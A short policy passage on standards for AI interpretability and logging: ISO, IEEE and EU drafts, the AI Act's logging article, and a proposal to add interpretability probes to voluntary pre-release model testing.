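Some official work comes close to this subject. ISO/IEC TS 6254 has the word "interpretability" in its title but no heading for circuits. ISO's August list, *New work items* (2026), includes proposals on AI in tourism data and on managing AI in space systems. None of the proposals it shows at the voting stage is about interpretability, although one month's list is weak evidence about the rest of the year. IEEE's P2976 project covers explainable systems in general.

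In Europe, the nearest project may be prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging. According to Mahale, it was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. An auditor cannot reconstruct an agent's decision if nobody recorded the steps. In its request for standards, reissued in June 2025, the European Commission asks for specifications that cover everything in the AI Act's article on logging, but it does not list what logs must contain. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Unless the standard sets a minimum for other systems, the provider of a credit agent can largely decide how much detail to record.

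The UK government's AI Security Institute and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Seth and Sankarapu describe the evidence from this testing as overwhelmingly behavioural. They also judge that the AI Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models rest on behavioural tests and documentation. Their pilot would add probes and patching under the existing agreements, so it would not need a new law or institution.
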